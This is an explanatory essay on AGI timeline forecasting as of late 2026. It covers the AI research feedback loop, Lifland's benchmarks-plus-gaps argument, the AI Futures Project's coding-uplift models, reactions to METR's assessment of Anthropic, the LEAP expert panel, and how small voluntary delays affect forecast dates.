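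Few forecasters expected a very large acceleration before this evidence. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR's pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed only eight experts and ten superforecasters. The experts gave a 20% chance that the pace of AI progress would triple. Anthropic's models have since begun improving about twice as fast as before, even though AI can't yet do all of a researcher's work. A threefold pace after full automation therefore looks more likely than it did then.

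### Chips that AI pays for

A company can buy more chips as its models improve, because better models bring in revenue and attract investors. Those chips then help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop adds to the software loop, so the two together can sustain an acceleration even if neither could alone.

Investment takes longer than software improvements to affect AI progress, because companies have to build data centres and connect them to power. Local opposition has also become a problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. In the long run, spending on chips can't keep growing much faster than the economy unless AI makes the economy grow faster too.

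Forecasters who expect AGI within a few years can assume a weaker feedback loop than those who predict an explosion. If the supply of chips keeps growing at its recent rate, progress may not slow down even if r × a is below 1, because the extra chips can make up for the diminishing returns.

### Acceleration in only some abilities

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. They think a self-sustaining acceleration in narrow abilities is more likely in the near future than one in both. AI might then improve quickly at programming, mathematics and other work that a computer can check, but much more slowly at work with vague goals or little data.

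In the model, A could grow explosively while the abilities AI still needs for AGI barely improve, because there is too little data. This would satisfy the premise that automated research makes AI improve much faster, but not the premise that the faster progress supplies everything AI is missing.

The two kinds of ability may not stay separate. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI that tries only to raise benchmark scores but discovers a way for models to learn quickly from little experience while in use. That method could make AI better at hospital work and management as well as programming. Current AI has made little progress on this kind of learning, so a forecaster who relies on such a discovery needs a reason to expect automated researchers to make it soon.

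## How forecasters turn the evidence into dates

Forecasters usually start by estimating when AI will reach a milestone short of AGI, such as the automation of coding or of AI research, because AGI doesn't correspond to a particular value on any measurement they could extrapolate. They then add time for the remaining progress to AGI. How much they add depends on how strong they think the feedback loop in AI research will be.

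### Benchmarks plus gaps

By early 2025, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had developed an argument of this kind, known as "benchmarks plus gaps". Lifland's milestone was AI that makes algorithms improve five times as fast as they would without post-2024 AI. He thought such AI would have to almost fully automate research engineering (setting up and monitoring experiments) and have research taste at least as good as the median researcher's at a leading company. The most relevant benchmark was RE-Bench, the set of open-ended machine-learning problems, and he gave AI roughly a 50% chance of saturating it by the end of 2025.

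An AI that does well on RE-Bench still can't do the whole job, so Lifland listed the main gaps. Real projects take longer, have worse feedback and involve much more code, and AI also has to become much cheaper or faster than people. He estimated how long AI would take to close each gap at 2024's pace and allowed for gaps he might have missed. He then adjusted for growth in computing power and for AI's help along the way. He found it plausible that AI would reach the milestone by the end of 2028, with AGI in a stricter sense perhaps a year or so later.

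Suppose AI saturates the benchmark at the end of 2025, and four gaps would take 12, 8, 6 and 4 months to close at the old pace. Closing them one after another would take 30 months at that pace, or 20 months if progress is now 1.5 times as fast, which gives August 2027. If developers work on all four at once, closing them takes only as long as the longest gap, which is 8 months at the faster pace and gives August 2026. The estimates for the gaps, and how far they overlap, can matter more than the date for the benchmark.

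The benchmark half of the argument was fairly accurate, since the best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, just above that of a human expert. The gaps are harder to check, and Lifland admitted that he had little data on them and had to make many judgement calls.

Critics object that the gaps will probably close more slowly than benchmark scores rise, because developers improve whatever they can measure, and a gap is more or less by definition something they can't yet measure well. Since then, AI has gained much more on task length than on work with poor feedback, which gives this objection some support. Another objection is that RE-Bench contains fairly straightforward engineering, so the argument provides little evidence about progress that needs new concepts. Lifland accepts that his method is weaker if most important progress comes from new concepts.

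The argument can also lengthen timelines. It was the main reason *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median forecast for AGI from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025.

Forecasters can also work backwards from a predicted date. Anthropic had said it expected AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from late 2025, Greenblatt worked out that for this to happen, AI would have to succeed by September 2026 at most engineering tasks that take a company's engineers many months. The trend in METR's time horizons pointed to a horizon of only about 16 hours by the end of 2026, so he gave the prediction a 6% chance.

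Time horizons then grew faster than he had extrapolated, reaching about a working week by September. But in October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, so progress was still far behind what Anthropic's prediction required.

### A model with three numbers

The AI Futures Project's simplest model forecasts when an Automated Coder will arrive. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI is no help, so the model extrapolates uplift minus 1. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives Kokotajlo's median estimates as of August 2026:

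- Coding uplift is 2.
- Uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months.
- An Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20.

Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings (log₂ 19), or 21 months at five months per doubling. Counting from August 2026 puts the arrival of an Automated Coder in May 2028.

All three numbers involve judgement. For the current uplift, Kokotajlo treated the 1.04 from METR's trial as roughly a lower bound and also considered the average uplift of 4 that Anthropic's staff reported in April. The figure from staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. Correcting for Mythos Preview, which was unusually far above Anthropic's trend, lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought the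 growth was slower.

He argued that exaggeration by staff has little effect on the doubling time unless staff have started to exaggerate more. It has a large effect on the starting point, as the table shows. Each row changes one of Kokotajlo's numbers and keeps the other two the same.

| Change | Doublings needed | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
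| Current uplift of 4 | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| Target uplift of 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |

The target of 32 is the median in the group's full model. Using 32 instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. This is why the group prefers uplift to time horizons, for which the target is much less certain.

The full model also lets growth speed up as AI takes over more coding tasks and accelerates research. Kokotajlo's date from this model was about December 2027, five months earlier than his date from the simple model. He then moved the date one month earlier.

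### Whether agreement between methods means much

The full model can also estimate the capability of an Automated Coder from time horizons or from the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Forecasters guess what the revenue will be when the company achieves an Automated Coder, then use this relationship to work out the corresponding capability level.

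With Kokotajlo's numbers, all three methods gave almost the same date, which made him slightly more confident. He also checked the date against the pace of the *AI 2027* scenario. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of that pace, and in early 2028 at 60%.

This agreement is weaker evidence than four independent measurements would be. The three methods share a forecast of how fast capabilities will grow, so an error in that forecast would shift all three results in the same direction. The inputs also tend to rise together, since a better coding agent speeds up engineers, completes longer tasks and earns more money. The comparison with *AI 2027* includes some of the same quantities. One person guessed the parameters for all three methods. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing numbers but admits it may have been unconsciously biased towards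 its existing views. Lifland did see the simple model's results before setting his numbers for uplift.

The August forecasts for an Automated Coder also show how much people can disagree while using the same model:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
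| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasters nearly agreed on how soon it could happen, but their 90% dates were up to forty years apart. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model. He had done the same with the group's previous model and thought later events showed he was right to. He also worried that a shortage of training data could slow progress. Halstead thought AI's unreliable judgement and poor alignment might hold back coding even as its technical skill improved.

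### How the group's dates moved in 2026

In December 2025, the group replaced the *AI 2027* forecasting model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the new model predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one did, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Three months later, in April, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved their dates for an Automated Coder earlier again. Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had switched to METR's revised task suite, added three new AI models, and shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).

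Kokotajlo also made a more subjective change. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much that he cut the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. This removed 1.6 doublings, which would take more than six months at his new pace and made up about a third of the whole shift in his forecast. The 80% horizon was about 1.5 hours at the time, and if it kept doubling every four months, it would not reach a working year until September 2029. His mid-2028 date therefore also depended on growth speeding up.

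By August, Kokotajlo's median had moved another half-year or so earlier, and Lifland's by about the same amount.

### The November update

On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development substantially. This milestone is more advanced than an Automated Coder. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the group's shortest timelines, had put his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher at the end of 2028. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028.

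METR's assessment was the forecasters' biggest reason. They used METR's estimates of the overall acceleration and of AI's share in it to calculate that AI had made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, a much larger effect than their model had predicted by November.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

| Method | Date |
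|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model of Davidson's, assuming a software intelligence explosion | Some time in 2027 |
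| Keep only runs of the full model with a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |

The last method simulates thousands of futures, each with different parameters. The forecasters keep only the runs in which AI has sped up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 and take the median date from those. But even with Kokotajlo's parameters, fewer than one run in 25 shows a speed-up that large, so the February date comes from a small and unusual subset of the runs. The date is later if the runs must also show a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May.

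This filtering is only as reliable as the figure of 1.7. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace had risen only 1.3 times, and the same arithmetic would then give a speed-up from AI of about 1.2 times. Readers can't judge which figure is more accurate because Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence.

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste depends less on METR's view of what caused the recent acceleration. It gives a date in 2027 without assuming that automation will speed up progress further, so it could be right even if AI caused little of that acceleration. But it does require the recent pace to last, and the date would be too early if that pace came from a temporary gain in reinforcement learning.

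Nearly all of these methods rely on data from Anthropic, whose models show a clearer acceleration in progress than Google DeepMind's. The methods also extrapolate from about a year of unusual growth, so their agreement on 2027 adds less confidence than the number of methods in the table suggests.

Lifland and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion about why their model had been wrong. But the error was in its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating it, which had also made its dates later than those of *AI 2027*. The older model's estimate seems to have been closer.

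### Others who moved later and then earlier

Jurkovic also moved his forecast later and then earlier again. His median was 2027 when he wrote the late-2024 essay about preparing for AGI within three years, and he later moved it to the end of 2029. On 17 November 2026 he brought it forward to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's assessment as the main reason.

In 2025, many forecasters moved their predicted dates later. Greenblatt had thought progress that year might be unusually fast, but it wasn't. By August, he believed that fully automating AI research before 2028 would probably require a breakthrough that made progress faster than existing trends. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that in February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2033, two years later than their estimate a year earlier. In 2020, their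 median estimate was 50 years away.

Changing a forecast twice is reasonable if the evidence changed twice. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks people reacted so strongly to METR's assessment because they had ignored earlier evidence, including what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about their own progress.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave much later dates in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

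The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

People who quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI leave out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century. Taking that into account, the experts' figures imply about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, and the chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

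LEAP's definition doesn't explain why its dates are decades later than the AI Futures Project's. LEAP's threshold is demanding, but the AI Futures Project's is harder to meet because it requires matching the very best experts at virtually everything. LEAP also requires most panellists to agree, which could add a delay, though hardly twenty years.

LEAP's other forecasts suggest that the panel expected AI to improve too slowly. When the survey opened, the record 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert also didn't expect AI to reach eight hours until 2030. Going from three hours to eight takes 1.4 doublings, which would take less than ten months even at the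 old pace of one every seven months.

A forecaster who is wrong about time horizons can still be right that AGI is far away, if AI takes longer to gain other abilities. But this panel would need reasons of that kind to support a distant date, and it answered six months before METR's assessment of Anthropic. The superforecasters' poor record in Todd's scoring is another reason for some caution about their date.

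### Later dates after November

Mowshowitz, who read METR's assessment, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that timelines should get shorter, but points out that past observations are noisy and that small changes in an exponential's growth rate can move a date a long way. He also reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

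Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR studied only how AI is automating AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from automated research to AI that is better than experts at everything. METR's assessment should not change the mind of someone who thinks that step will be slow because AI lacks data from other fields. This is a good objection to the forecast of expert-level AI before 2028, but not to the forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

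He also thinks Anthropic's staff greatly overestimate their uplift. Greenblatt's model gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computation for experiments 0.45, so even an uplift of 7 would make research 2.9 times as fast. That would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 91% of its experimental computation, or 98% of its researchers, than give up AI. Tadepalli doubts that its researchers would agree.

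OpenAI's survey gives a much lower figure. The median respondent would have given up 30% of their team's computation to keep the best AI. That would slow research to 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its speed, which corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3. But the question compared the best AI with GPT-5.2, an older model, rather than with no AI, so the true uplift must be higher than 1.3 if GPT-5.2 was any help.

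Much of the disagreement about dates is about the size of this uplift. In Kokotajlo's three-parameter model, the uplift of 12 that Anthropic's staff reported in October would put an Automated Coder in February 2027, while an uplift of 1.3 would put it in April 2029. Both figures cover research work more broadly than coding, but they show how far the date can move even if forecasters agree about the trend.

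Tadepalli's other evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up. Its new Gemini models do very well on benchmarks, which would be odd if progress depended mainly on having the best internal AI. He admits that DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind. Naam is sceptical because of the large gap between METR's time horizons and those for real work at OpenAI and Google. Neither proposes another date, so their arguments are better reasons to doubt 2027 than to believe in any particular later year.

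### What "no slowdown" excludes

The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the assumption that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Until August 2026 the group had not been clear about this, and its members had made different assumptions, so its older dates are not perfectly comparable with the new ones.

The condition excludes a government ban, an international treaty, or an agreement between companies to hold back. It also excludes large voluntary delays, but the delays companies have announced so far are small. Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that this postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

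A six-week delay to a training run can shrink to a few days because Anthropic continues its smaller-scale research in the meantime. When the run starts, it can use better algorithms and make up much of the lost time. Other companies also keep working.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated these rules with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. The 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and the 60-day wait by 126. The total delay is longer than a single wait, presumably because the rule applies to each new model, but it isn't much longer because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

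None of these measures would change a forecast of 2027 by more than a few months, but a serious slowdown would. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement, and he thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risks very small. If this happened, a Superhuman AI Researcher would not arrive in 2027, but that would not count against his forecast.

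Predicting when AGI will actually arrive requires estimating how likely AI development is to be disrupted. In early 2025, Jurkovic's median was 2027 for AGI and about mid-2029 for superintelligence, with the gap largely due to possible treaties, pauses, sabotage and war. LEAP's question did not exclude such disruptions, so its later dates may partly reflect an expectation that people will slow AI down.
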